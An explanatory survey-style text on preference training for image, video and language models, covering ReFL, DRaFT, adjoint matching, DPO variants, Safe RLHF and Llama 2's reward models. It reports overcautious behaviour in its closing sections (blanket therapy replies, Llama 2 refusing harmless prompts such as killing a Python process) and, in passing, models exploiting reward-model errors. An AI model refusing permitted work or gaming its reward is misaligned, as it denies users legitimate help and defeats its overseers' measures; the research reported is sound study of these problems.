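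DiffusionNFT claimed to be up to 25 times as efficient as Flow-GRPO. Its GenEval score rose from 0.24 to 0.98 within 1,000 steps, while Flow-GRPO needed more than 5,000 to reach 0.95. The score started low because DiffusionNFT does not use classifier-free guidance, so part of the gain replaces what guidance would have supplied. All these speed-ups were reported by the inventors of the faster method. Flow-GRPO is also an early baseline, and the branching methods had already reduced the computation it needed.

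### Training with noise, generating without it

Users normally run a flow-matching model with its deterministic sampler, even if training used the stochastic one. The two samplers should give the same distribution of images for the pretrained model, but this is no longer guaranteed after reinforcement learning. The stochastic sampler's correction term relies on a fixed relation between the velocity and the distribution of noisy images. The reward depends only on finished images, and nothing in the training preserves that relation at intermediate steps.

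Sheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF*, studied the resulting reward gap, which is the difference in average reward between stochastic and deterministic sampling from the same fine-tuned model. For simple Gaussian distributions, they calculated the gap and showed that it shrinks towards zero as the denoising process gets longer. For general models, they proved an upper bound that grows with the noise, roughly as its square once the noise is large.

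They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 with DDPO. After 200 steps of training on ImageReward with 1.2 times the standard noise, the model scored 1.03 with stochastic sampling and 0.92 with deterministic sampling. The original model scored 0.32, so the fine-tuned model kept most of its improvement with deterministic sampling. Training with standard noise gave 0.84 with deterministic sampling, and training with 1.5 times the standard noise gave 0.77. A little extra noise therefore helped, though when PickScore was the reward, the best noise level depended on the measure.

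In a longer run on PickScore, the ImageReward gap between the two samplers was 0.160 before training and fell to 0.020 after 1,400 steps. Fine-tuning therefore did not create the gap in this experiment. Much of it probably came from the finite number of sampling steps, which affects the two samplers differently. At step 1,476 the reward collapsed, and the gap jumped to 0.564. The Flux experiments used MixGRPO, which adds noise only within a window of steps that moves along the trajectory. In those experiments, deterministic sampling scored higher on ImageReward than the mixed sampler.

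The DanceGRPO results support the same conclusion, because Xue and colleagues trained with the stochastic sampler but evaluated with a deterministic one. The mismatch seems to do only modest harm as long as training remains stable.

### Which methods do released models use?

In May 2025, Xue and colleagues wrote that production image and video models relied mainly on DPO and ReFL because earlier policy-gradient methods had been unstable at scale. ByteDance, for example, trained its video generator *Seedance 1.0* to maximise the combined score of its reward models directly, much as ReFL does, and reported that this worked better than DPO, PPO or GRPO.

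Developers began using GRPO to train released models within months. Alibaba's *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes using DPO for most of the preference training, because it takes less compute to scale, and then a smaller round of GRPO that follows the Flow-GRPO method. Tencent's *HunyuanImage 3.0 Technical Report* (2025) lists DPO and MixGRPO among several stages of preference training. For video, Meituan's *LongCat-Video Technical Report* (2025) describes GRPO with several rewards at once. HPSv3 scores visual quality, and models based on VideoAlign score motion and fit to the prompt. The motion model received only greyscale clips, so that attractive colours could not raise its score.

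## Can preferences be used without reinforcement learning?

Developers of image and video generators trained on human preferences before GRPO became practical for them, and their two main methods, ReFL and DPO, do not use a policy gradient. ReFL passes the reward model's gradient into the generator. DPO, which developers of language models also use, learns directly from preference pairs without a separate reward model. A simpler alternative to both leaves the generator unchanged.

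### Choosing the best of several outputs

Best-of-n selection generates $n$ outputs for a prompt, scores them with a reward model and keeps the one with the highest score. On average, the selected output scores higher than a fraction $n/(n+1)$ of the outputs the model might produce, which is 80% for four outputs, 94% for 16 and 98.5% for 64. Each fourfold increase in the number of outputs therefore gains less than the one before. Selection also keeps outputs close to the original model's, with a KL divergence of at most $\log n-(n-1)/n$, or about 1.8 for 16 outputs.

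Xu and colleagues used ImageReward to select images from sets of 9, 25 or 64 per prompt. Annotators preferred its choices to randomly chosen images 77.1% of the time, and to those chosen by plain CLIP 69.3% of the time. For text, Kirk and colleagues found that best-of-16 summaries were better than those from PPO. But users have to wait for all the extra outputs with every request, and Xu and colleagues developed ReFL to avoid that delay.

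### Differentiating through the reward model

People's preferences have no derivative, but as *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) points out, a neural network that predicts those preferences does. If every step from the generator's parameters to the score is differentiable, the chain rule gives the direction in which to change the parameters:

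$$\nabla_\theta\, r(x_0,c) = \left(\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial\theta}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_{x_0} r(x_0,c)$$

A policy gradient uses only the score, which is one number per image. The reward's gradient also shows how a small change to each part of the image would affect the score.

Suppose a generator outputs a single number with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and the reward is $-(x-3)^2$. Raising the mean increases the expected reward at a rate of 4. Differentiating the reward estimates this rate as 3.8 from a sample of 1.1 and 3.96 from a sample of 1.02. A policy gradient that subtracts the expected reward gives 4.0 for the first sample but only 0.18 for the second. Both methods are correct on average, but the policy gradient needs many more samples for a reliable estimate.

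The reward has to be differentiable, which excludes a person's click, a count of objects or an exact check of the text on a sign. Researchers can sometimes substitute a similar reward. In *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) wanted images that compress well, but standard JPEG software has no usable derivative, so they wrote a differentiable version and rewarded images that changed little when compressed. For language models, the main obstacle is that sampling picks discrete tokens, so a tiny change in the parameters either leaves the text as it was or replaces a whole word.

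### ReFL

ReFL updates the generator from a single denoising step near the end of the trajectory:

1. The sampler starts from noise and denoises as usual, without recording anything for the gradient, until it reaches a randomly chosen late step.
2. The network runs once more, this time with its computations recorded, and its noise estimate gives a direct guess at the finished picture, $\hat x_0 = \big(x_t-\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta\big)/\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$.
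3. The decoder turns the guess into pixels, and the reward model scores it.
4. The gradient passes back through the reward model, the decoder and that one run of the network, and the optimiser updates the parameters.

Xu and colleagues chose late steps after scoring such guesses throughout a 40-step trajectory. Until step 15, every guess scored badly. After step 30, the scores generally separated good images from bad ones, so ReFL picks one of the last ten steps. To limit overfitting, they also continued ordinary training on 625,000 captioned images.

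On 466 prompts from real users, annotators preferred ReFL's images 58.8% of the time over those of the original Stable Diffusion v1.4. Reward-weighted training won only 39.5% of comparisons with the original. RAFT, which fine-tunes a model on its own best images, won 49.9% after one round and 21.0% after three. In direct comparisons, ReFL won 67% of the time against reward-weighted training and 60% against one round of RAFT.

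### DRaFT and AlignProp

Clark and colleagues' method, DRaFT, scores the finished image instead of a guess. In its basic form, it passes the gradient back through all 50 denoising steps. This would ordinarily need enormous memory, because the computer has to store the network's intermediate results at every step.

Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*, estimated that a similar method, AlignProp, would need about 1 terabyte of memory for one image. Two techniques reduced this to 15 gigabytes, which fits on a single graphics processor. The first was to freeze the original network and train only small added matrices, called low-rank adapters (LoRA), which cut the number of trained parameters from 800 million to 800,000 and halved the memory. The second, gradient checkpointing, saved most of the rest by storing only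 some intermediate results and recalculating the others when computing the gradient. This roughly doubles the processing for each training step.

Even with enough memory, the full chain is hard to train. The gradient passes back through the network once for each step, and it can grow each time. If it grew by 10% per step, it would be about 117 times as large after 50 steps. Clark and colleagues observed such growth, and limiting the gradient's size only partly solved the problem. Prabhudesai and colleagues found that, within two epochs of full backpropagation, the model produced the same image for every prompt.

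Truncation backpropagates the gradient through only the last $K$ steps. Clark and colleagues found that small values of $K$ gave better results and faster training, and that $K=1$ gave the best reward for the computing time. Training on the last step alone can change the whole image because the same network performs every step. When the researchers used the trained adapters in only part of the trajectory, they found that the adapters also mattered in the early steps, which had never received a gradient directly.

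The most efficient version of DRaFT, DRaFT-LV, reduces the randomness in this last-step gradient. It makes copies of the finished image, adds a little fresh noise to each, denoises them again and averages the resulting gradients. Using two copies made training about twice as efficient with 10% more computation.

AlignProp instead draws $K$ at random between 0 and 50 for each update, so that early steps sometimes receive a gradient. After 100 epochs, this gave an average HPSv2 score of 0.330, against 0.314 with $K=10$ and 0.291 with $K=1$. Clark and colleagues had found the opposite ordering, but Xu and colleagues reported that training on the last step alone was very unstable. All three groups used early versions of Stable Diffusion, so the best truncation probably depends on settings such as the learning rate and the length of training.

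### Are reward gradients faster than DDPO?

Clark and colleagues report that DRaFT maximised the aesthetic score more than 200 times faster than DDPO. They used corrected figures from the DDPO researchers because the aesthetic results in the original DDPO paper came from a faulty implementation. In the corrected figures, DDPO reached an aesthetic score of 7.4 after scoring 50,000 images. Prabhudesai and colleagues report that AlignProp reached an HPSv2 score of 0.28 in 48 minutes, while DDPO took about 23 hours on the same four graphics processors.

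Human raters also preferred AlignProp's images, in a study that collected 500 responses to each question. They preferred its image quality to DDPO's 82.4% of the time and to ReFL's 71.2% of the time. They thought its images fit the prompt better in 63.6% of comparisons with DDPO and 65.0% with ReFL. But DDPO's HPSv2 score on new prompts had risen only from 0.286 to 0.293 by the end of training, while AlignProp's had reached 0.332. The test therefore compares the methods after a limited run and doesn't show which would be better if both trained until they stopped improving.

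Zhang and colleagues, using far more computing power, found that human raters ranked their policy gradient method above DRaFT and ReFL, although ReFL had the highest reward. A method that raises the reward faster can also start optimizing for the reward model's errors sooner. In longer runs, DRaFT began to produce very similar images. Clark and colleagues found that scaling down the trained adapters, which moves the model partway back to the original, limited this better than a KL penalty or early stopping.

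The reward gradient can be misleading even when it only steers the sampler. In *Alignment of Diffusion Model and Flow Matching for Text-to-Image Generation*, Ouyang, Xie and colleagues (2026) steered a diffusion model with PickScore's gradient. Weak steering had no visible effect, and strong steering filled the images with artefacts. They then trained a small network to estimate a smoother correction, and report results comparable to those of fine-tuned models with at least 60% less computation.

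### Adjoint matching

ReFL, DRaFT and AlignProp raise the average reward without aiming for a particular distribution of images. *Adjoint Matching* (2024) aims for the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, in which each image's original probability is multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then normalised. It treats fine-tuning as a problem in stochastic optimal control, the mathematics of steering a random process at the lowest cost. The new model adds a push $u$ to each step of a stochastic sampler and maximises

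$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{r(x_0)}{\beta}-\frac12\int\|u(x_t,t)\|^2\,dt\right]$$

When the push is scaled by the sampler's noise, the expected value of the second term equals the KL divergence between the new and original trajectories.

Solving this problem with an ordinary sampler gives a biased result, because training cannot change the distribution of the starting noise. Suppose half of all starting noises always lead to a picture of a cat, with a reward of 0, and the other half always lead to a dog, with a reward of 1. With $\beta=1$, the optimal model should draw dogs 73% of the time. But the penalty prevents each starting noise from leading to an animal it never produced before, so the trained model would still draw dogs 50% of the time.

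The remedy is to add so much noise during sampling that the finished image no longer depends on the starting noise. Every starting noise then leads to the same distribution of images, and training can make dogs more likely from every start. This noise schedule is called memoryless. For a rectified flow it is $\sigma_t=\sqrt{2t/(1-t)}$, about twice as much noise as Flow-GRPO normally uses. The noise is necessary only during training, and the fine-tuned model can still use a deterministic sampler.

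To train the push, the method generates a trajectory and calculates the reward's gradient at the finished image. It carries this gradient back through the frozen original model to get a vector $a_t$ at each step, then trains the new model by regression to reduce $\|u_\theta(x_t,t)-\sigma_t a_t\|^2$. The policy update itself therefore doesn't need a gradient through the whole chain, but the reward must still be differentiable.

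DRaFT scored higher than adjoint matching on the training reward but lower on preference scores that neither method had trained on. Adjoint matching also produced more varied images for each prompt. These results suggest that adjoint matching overfitted the reward less, though they come from automatic measures.

### Direct preference optimisation

DPO uses the same optimum to avoid training a reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solved the formula for the optimal policy for the reward:

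$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Any policy can serve as a reward model by giving high scores to responses that it makes more likely than the reference model does.

Nobody can compute the normalising constant $Z(x)$ in practice. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both, so it cancels. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the policy being trained and substituting the difference into the usual reward-model loss gives

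$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Training needs only the policy, the reference model and a fixed set of preference pairs. It doesn't require generating responses or tuning a value network.

At the start, the policy and the reference model are identical, so the predicted probability of each human choice is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training makes the preferred response three times as likely as before and the rejected one a third as likely. With $\beta=0.1$, the score difference is $0.1\times(\log 3+\log 3)=0.22$. The predicted probability rises to 0.55, and the loss falls to 0.59. Pairs in which the human choice already has a high predicted probability have less effect on later updates, as in reward-model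 training.

DPO and KL-penalised reinforcement learning have the same optimum if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the data covers all the relevant responses and the policy can represent the solution. In practice the data covers only a few responses per prompt, and the loss depends only on how their probabilities change relative to each other. If the preferred response falls from 0.02 to 0.01 and the rejected one from 0.04 to 0.001, the loss still drops, from 0.69 to 0.55. Most of the probability these two responses had is now on responses that nobody judged. PPO would sample and score some of those responses, whereas DPO never generates them.

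Later methods change the loss or the data it needs. IPO adds a safeguard against overfitting, ORPO removes the reference model, and KTO learns from single outputs marked good or bad, according to Liu and colleagues' survey of alignment for diffusion models.

### Diffusion-DPO

DPO needs the log-probability of each output, which a diffusion model cannot provide for a finished image. Wallace, Dang and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Model Alignment Using Direct Preference Optimization*, derived a substitute. They first applied DPO to whole denoising trajectories, whose probabilities are products of known step probabilities. This replaces the KL divergence between image distributions with the larger divergence between trajectory distributions, as DPOK does.

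A preference dataset contains finished images but not the trajectories that led to them. The researchers therefore added noise to each image with the usual forward process and used the noisy versions as the missing states. They also simplified training by using one random noise level at a time instead of all of them together. This relies on Jensen's inequality, which for this loss means that the average of the losses at separate steps is at least as large as the loss at the average score difference. If two steps give score differences of 2 and −2, their average loss is 1.13, whereas the loss at their average difference, zero, is 0.69. Training reduces the larger quantity, which is an upper bound on the smaller one.

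After these changes, the comparison of probabilities becomes a comparison of squared errors in the estimated noise. With constants included in $\beta$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(-\frac{\beta}{2}\Big[\Delta(x_t^w,\epsilon^w)-\Delta(x_t^l,\epsilon^l)\Big]\right)\right]$$

$$\Delta(x_t,\epsilon)=\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\|^2-\|\epsilon-\epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t,t,c)\|^2$$

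The quantity $\Delta$ is negative when the policy denoises an image better than the reference model does. Training therefore makes the policy relatively better at denoising preferred images and relatively worse at denoising rejected ones.

Small differences in error matter because $\beta$ is large, typically 5,000 when errors are averaged over all the numbers in the latent. If the policy's error is 0.0003 lower than the reference model's on the preferred image and 0.0001 higher on the rejected one, the score difference is $2{,}500\times0.0004=1$. The predicted probability of the human choice is then 0.73.

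Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned SDXL, a larger successor to the early Stable Diffusion models, on 851,293 pairs from an extended version of Pick-a-Pic. Five labellers judged each comparison, and the majority preferred the fine-tuned model to the original 70.0% of the time on PartiPrompts and 64.7% on the HPSv2 prompts. The majority also preferred it to the full SDXL system, which adds a second network to refine the image, in 69% and 64% of comparisons respectively.

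Training SDXL simply to imitate the preferred images made it worse, probably because many of them came from weaker generators. DPO can still learn from these images because it contrasts each one with the rejected image in its pair. Stability AI soon applied DPO to the large versions of Stable Diffusion 3, as Liu and colleagues note.

Preference pairs still have weaknesses. Wu, Ruan and colleagues argue in *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* (2025) that a choice between two excellent images conveys little, and that a choice between two poor ones provides no good example to follow. They instead use high-quality images as positive examples and the model's own current images as negative ones. Cheng Xian, Li and colleagues add in *Free Lunch Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models without Preference Image Pairs* (2025) that old preference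 data may stop being useful when developers switch to a new generator. They compare an image's true caption with a version that a language model has altered, for example by changing "inside" to "outside". Their loss needs no human choices, but it can only teach a model to follow captions, because it never compares the quality of two images.

### Text models that use diffusion

Some language models also generate by diffusion. LLaDA, one of the best known, starts from a response made up entirely of masked tokens and fills them in over several steps, in any order. Like an image model, it has no simple formula for the probability of a complete response. Ma and colleagues give the usual lower bound on the log-probability:

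$$\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{t,\,y_t}\left[\frac1t\sum_{i:\,y_t^i\ \text{masked}}\log p_\theta(y^i\mid y_t,x)\right]$$

Each token of the response is masked with probability $t$, and the model predicts the hidden ones. *LLaDA 1.5* (2025) applies DPO using a bound on the response's log-probability, estimated from these predictions, in place of the true value. Estimating the bound from a few random masks is noisy, and the noise also biases the loss because the logistic function is curved. The paper reduces the noise by sampling more values of $t$, drawing one mask at each, and giving the policy and the reference model the same masks so that many of the errors cancel. Training on 350,000 preference pairs raised LLaDA's score by 4.7 points on the mathematics test GSM8K and 4.0 points on the instruction-following test IFEval. Neither result separates the effect of preference training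 from that of additional high-quality data.

### Does reinforcement learning earn its cost?

The case for DPO is that it can match PPO with less computing power and fewer parts that can fail. Rafailov and colleagues compared the two on summarizing Reddit posts. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the human-written references about 61% of the time and PPO's about 57%, with each method at its best sampling temperature. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time.

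Later studies with more carefully tuned PPO reached a different result. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) found that PPO did better than DPO on every task tested, from dialogue to competitive programming. Normalised advantages, large batches and a slowly updated reference model were important for PPO's performance. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) trained a 13-billion-parameter model with both algorithms on the same preference datasets. PPO scored higher by at most 2.5 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in general tasks. Better preference data improved instruction following and truthfulness by as much as 8 points. For a developer with a limited budget, improving the data may therefore help more than switching from DPO to PPO.

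PPO uses a different loss from ordinary DPO and also trains on new outputs from the current policy, two differences that are easy to confuse. DPO can use new outputs too if a person, a reward model or another AI system labels them during training. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (2024) used a language model to label them. Human raters preferred online versions of DPO and two related methods to the offline versions about 66% of the time. In a four-way comparison on summaries, they chose online DPO 58% of the time, more often than reinforcement learning from human feedback, reinforcement learning from AI feedback or the supervised model.

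*Understanding the Performance Gap between Online and Offline Alignment Algorithms* (2024) also found that online training outperformed offline training at the same KL divergence from the reference model. Neither the coverage nor the quality of the offline data fully explained the gap. Policies trained offline were better than those trained online at telling which of two responses people preferred, but worse at writing good responses. Together these results suggest that much of PPO's advantage comes from training the policy on its own current outputs, which does not require a policy gradient.

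In *SAIL*, He, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested whether an image model could supply its own new training pairs. They first trained it with Diffusion-DPO on 50,000 human choices. In each later round, the model generated eight images per prompt and ranked them with the reward implied by its own denoising errors. The best and worst images became a new preference pair, and the researchers mixed these pairs with the human data. The table gives scores on 500 Pick-a-Pic prompts.

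| Training | PickScore, SD 1.5 | ImageReward, SD 1.5 | PickScore, SDXL | ImageReward, SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.62 | −0.013 | 22.13 | 0.689 |
| Diffusion-DPO, about 800,000 human pairs | 21.07 | 0.206 | 22.59 | 0.934 |
| Diffusion-DPO, 50,000 human pairs | 20.80 | 0.072 | 22.40 | 0.871 |
| SAIL, 50,000 human pairs plus its own | 21.00 | 0.233 | 22.51 | 0.984 |

The rounds of self-labelled images roughly made up for 750,000 missing human choices. Some of the gain may come from longer training, and no people judged these results. But the table supports the view that training on new outputs helps even without reinforcement learning.

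There are fewer direct comparisons with policy gradients for images. In the Flow-GRPO experiments, GRPO did best and online DPO came second, ahead of offline DPO. *Delving into RL for Image Generation with CoT* (2025) compared DPO and GRPO on Janus-Pro, which generates images token by token. DPO did better on prompts like those in training, but GRPO did better on a different benchmark. ByteDance got its best results for Seedance by maximising its reward models directly. These results do not establish a general ranking, because each group tuned its own preferred method.

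The strongest reason to use a policy gradient is that it works with any score, including exact checks of counting or spelling, which have no derivative. These checks can score any number of new images without human labels. DPO can also use them if the scores are turned into pairs, but this discards the size of the differences between scores. Reward gradients are much faster when the reward is a differentiable model of how good an image looks. If developers have only a fixed set of human choices, DPO is the simplest way to train on them.

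## Does training on a learned reward make models safer?

Preference training makes a model safer only to the extent that the people comparing outputs penalise harm. InstructGPT's labellers prioritised helpfulness, so Ouyang and colleagues' safety tests of the model show how a reward aimed mainly at helpfulness affects toxicity and bias.

### Toxicity and bias in InstructGPT

RealToxicityPrompts is a collection of sentence openings from the web, some of which tend to lead to offensive continuations. Ouyang and colleagues had each model continue 5,000 of them, and an automatic classifier scored the toxicity of the continuations from 0 to 1. The table gives average scores for the 175-billion-parameter models. The averages are higher than they would be on ordinary text because the researchers deliberately included many toxic openings.

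| Instruction in the prompt | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning | PPO | InstructGPT (PPO-ptx) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.228 | 0.234 |
| Be respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.205 | 0.196 |
| Be biased | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.427 | 0.400 |

When given no instruction, InstructGPT was no less toxic than GPT-3. When the prompt asked for respectful text, InstructGPT's average toxicity score was 16% lower than GPT-3's, and Ouyang and colleagues report about 25% fewer toxic outputs. When the prompt asked for biased text, its score was 40% higher than GPT-3's. Human ratings on 1,729 text openings confirmed the results for the respectful instruction and for no instruction. Reinforcement learning had made the model better at following instructions, including harmful ones.

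Human raters found the supervised model the least toxic but liked its continuations least. The researchers suspected that the model was writing very short or broken text, so a low toxicity score on its own can be misleading.

InstructGPT was not less biased than GPT-3 either. The researchers tested both models on Winogender and CrowS-Pairs, two datasets of sentence pairs that differ in a detail such as the gender of the person described. They used entropy to measure how evenly a model splits its probability between the two sentences. An even split has an entropy of 1 bit, and a 92% to 8% split has about 0.4. On CrowS-Pairs, GPT-3 averaged 0.410 and InstructGPT 0.413. When InstructGPT was instructed to be respectful, its average fell to 0.243, about the entropy of a 96% to 4% split. By this measure the instruction made it more biased, but entropy shows only how strongly a model prefers one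 sentence, not whether that sentence contains the stereotype.

### When helpfulness and harmlessness conflict

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. Crowdworkers chatted with a 52-billion-parameter Anthropic model that offered two responses at each turn. For helpfulness, they asked for help and chose the more helpful and honest response. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke harmful behaviour, a task known as red-teaming, and chose the more harmful response. The initial dataset had about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. The researchers let the crowdworkers decide what counted as helpful or harmful, and agreed with their choices only about 63% of the time.

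A reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons, or only on harmlessness comparisons, scored far below chance on the other kind. If what it had learned were merely irrelevant there, it would have scored about 50%. A model trained only on helpfulness learns to favor more complete answers because they usually win in ordinary conversations, so it picks the wrong response when someone asks for help with a bank robbery, where the more complete answer is usually more harmful.

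Training on both kinds of data largely solved this problem, especially for large models. When the researchers gave the harmlessness loss ten times as much weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for a reward model with 13 million parameters but by 1.5% for one with 52 billion. They suggest that a large model can better tell harmful requests from reasonable ones and apply a different standard to each.

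The policies trained on these rewards showed the same conflict. Crowdworkers could easily provoke harmful responses from a model trained only for helpfulness, while a model trained for both goals was much less harmful and still very helpful. But some earlier versions gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. These versions scored near the top of the training data's range for harmlessness but could still improve on helpfulness.

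Bai and colleagues attribute this partly to how they collected the data. A flat refusal is easy to learn and scores well on a red-teaming prompt. Crowdworkers always continued the conversation with the more harmful response, so the data contained few examples of good replies later in these conversations, such as one that explains the problem and tries to talk the user out of it. They reduced the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning, and recommended that others ask crowdworkers for the best response instead of the worst.

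The training did not remove social bias. It made the model's language about all racial and religious groups more positive, but its gender biases still closely followed those of the underlying language model.

### Llama 2's two reward models

Meta trained two reward models for its Llama 2 chat models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, so that neither had to learn both goals equally well. *Llama 2* (2023) reports using more than 1.4 million comparisons that Meta collected itself. For safety, annotators wrote prompts intended to provoke unsafe responses, chose the safer of two responses and marked whether each was safe. In 18% of these pairs only the chosen response was safe, in 47% both were, and in 35% neither was. Meta left out pairs in which the annotator preferred an unsafe response to a safe one.

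The table shows how often each reward model agreed with annotators on Meta's test data. "Clear cases" are pairs in which the annotator called one response significantly better.

| Reward model | Safety, all pairs | Safety, clear cases | Helpfulness, all pairs | Helpfulness, clear cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 64.5% | 94.3% | 56.2% | 64.6% |
| Helpfulness | 62.8% | 89.9% | 63.2% | 80.7% |

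Specialising helped, but the helpfulness model was only slightly less accurate than the safety model on safety. This differs from Bai and colleagues' result, probably because Meta's helpfulness model was also trained on some safety comparisons. The average accuracies are low mainly because many pairs were close, and annotators also agreed less on those pairs.

PPO needs a single reward, so Meta combined the safety score $R_s$ and the helpfulness score $R_h$, both between 0 and 1, with a simple rule:

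$$R(x,y)=\begin{cases}R_s(x,y) & \text{if } x \text{ is a safety prompt or } R_s(x,y)<0.15\\ R_h(x,y) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the response to an ordinary question scores 0.9 for helpfulness. Its reward is 0.9 if its safety score is 0.6, but if its safety score is 0.1, which is below the threshold of 0.15, its reward is 0.1 regardless of its helpfulness. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses below the threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of all unsafe responses. For prompts that annotators had not marked as risky, the rule therefore missed many unsafe responses in order to avoid penalising safe ones. The reward also jumps at the threshold, so raising this response's safety score from 0.149 to 0.151 would raise its reward from 0.149 to 0.9.

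Meta tested whether safety data made the model less helpful by keeping about 900,000 helpfulness examples fixed and varying the number of safety examples from zero to about 100,000. With more safety examples, safety scores rose markedly and the worst responses gradually disappeared, while the average helpfulness score stayed the same. Meta's own reward models produced these scores, and they could share blind spots with the models they helped train. The result also depends on having nine times as many helpfulness examples as safety examples.

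### Safety as a constraint

A fixed rule or weighting stays the same throughout training, even though the model may be unsafe at the start and overcautious later. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) instead sets a limit on harm and automatically adjusts how strongly to enforce it during training. Crowdworkers ranked pairs of responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They also marked each response as safe or unsafe, and a safe response had to pose no risk in any of 14 categories.

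The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model $R$. The harmlessness data trains a cost model $C$, which gives higher scores to more harmful responses. Comparisons alone do not show where harm begins, because they leave the zero point of the scores undetermined. The safety labels settle this. With $y_1$ as the more harmful response, and $s=+1$ for an unsafe label and $-1$ for a safe one, the loss is

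$$\mathcal{L}_C=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(C(x,y_1)-C(x,y_2)\big)+\log\sigma\big(s_1C(x,y_1)\big)+\log\sigma\big(s_2C(x,y_2)\big)\Big]$$

The last two terms compare each response with an imaginary one on the boundary, where the cost is zero. A cost of 1.5 then means an 82% probability that the response is unsafe.

Ideally, no response would have a positive cost, but reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that for every possible response. Dai and colleagues therefore limit the average:

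$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big]+d\le 0$$

A larger $d$ makes the limit stricter. The Lagrangian method turns the constraint into a penalty with an adjustable weight $\lambda$, the Lagrange multiplier:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\lambda\ge0}\ \Big[-\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big]+\lambda\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big]+d\Big)\Big]$$

Training alternates between updating the policy and updating $\lambda$. PPO improves the policy for the current $\lambda$, in effect using $R-\lambda C$ as the reward. Then $\lambda$ rises if the average cost is above the limit and falls if it is below.

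Suppose a model can answer a risky question with harmful detail, for a reward of 2 and a cost of 1, or cautiously, for a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. With $\lambda=0.2$, the detailed answer scores 1.8 and the cautious one 1.2, so training favours the detailed answer. This pushes the average cost above the limit, so $\lambda$ rises. Once $\lambda$ passes 0.5, the cautious answer scores higher. But if $d=0$, a model that gives the harmful answer half the time also satisfies the constraint, because the costs average to zero. Setting $d=0.5$ limits harmful answers to a quarter of responses. The method controls average harm but does not guarantee that any particular response is safe.

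Dai and colleagues put Alpaca-7B, an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA, through three rounds of this training, adding prompts that had exposed weaknesses in the model from the second round on. In their human evaluation, the share of harmful responses fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and the responses also became more helpful. Adjusting the weight between the two goals during training balanced them better than keeping it fixed. But Alpaca had little safety training to begin with, and a model that already refuses most harmful requests would have much less to gain.

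*PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), also from Peking University, found that models trained with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness were safer than those trained with a single preference label. An earlier dataset paper from the university, *BeaverTails* (2023), reported that the same kind of training lowered Alpaca's harmfulness scores on red-teaming prompts. Those scores came from a fixed cost model, so they are weaker evidence than human ratings.

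Later methods mostly try to strengthen the guarantee or simplify the training. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), HC-RLHF replaces the limit on average cost with a safety guarantee that holds with high probability, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs. SafeDPO solves the constrained problem by supervised learning, much as DPO does for ordinary preferences. The 2026 paper's method, LARA, leaves the model's weights unchanged and balances reward against cost during text generation. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty instead of the changing multiplier.

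### Unwanted refusals and rule-based rewards

Safety training can also make a model refuse harmless requests. Meta found that Llama 2, when trained on all the safety data, wrongly refused only about 0.05% of the prompts in its ordinary helpfulness tests. The rate was much higher on 210 harmless prompts chosen to sound dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet. The rate rose on both sets as Meta added safety data.

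Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe prompts of this kind for *XSTest*, including a question about how to kill (that is, stop) a Python process. With its original system prompt, the largest Llama 2 chat model refused 38% of them outright. Such prompts are rare in everyday use, so this figure does not show how often users would see refusals. But it suggests that the model had partly learned to react to particular words.

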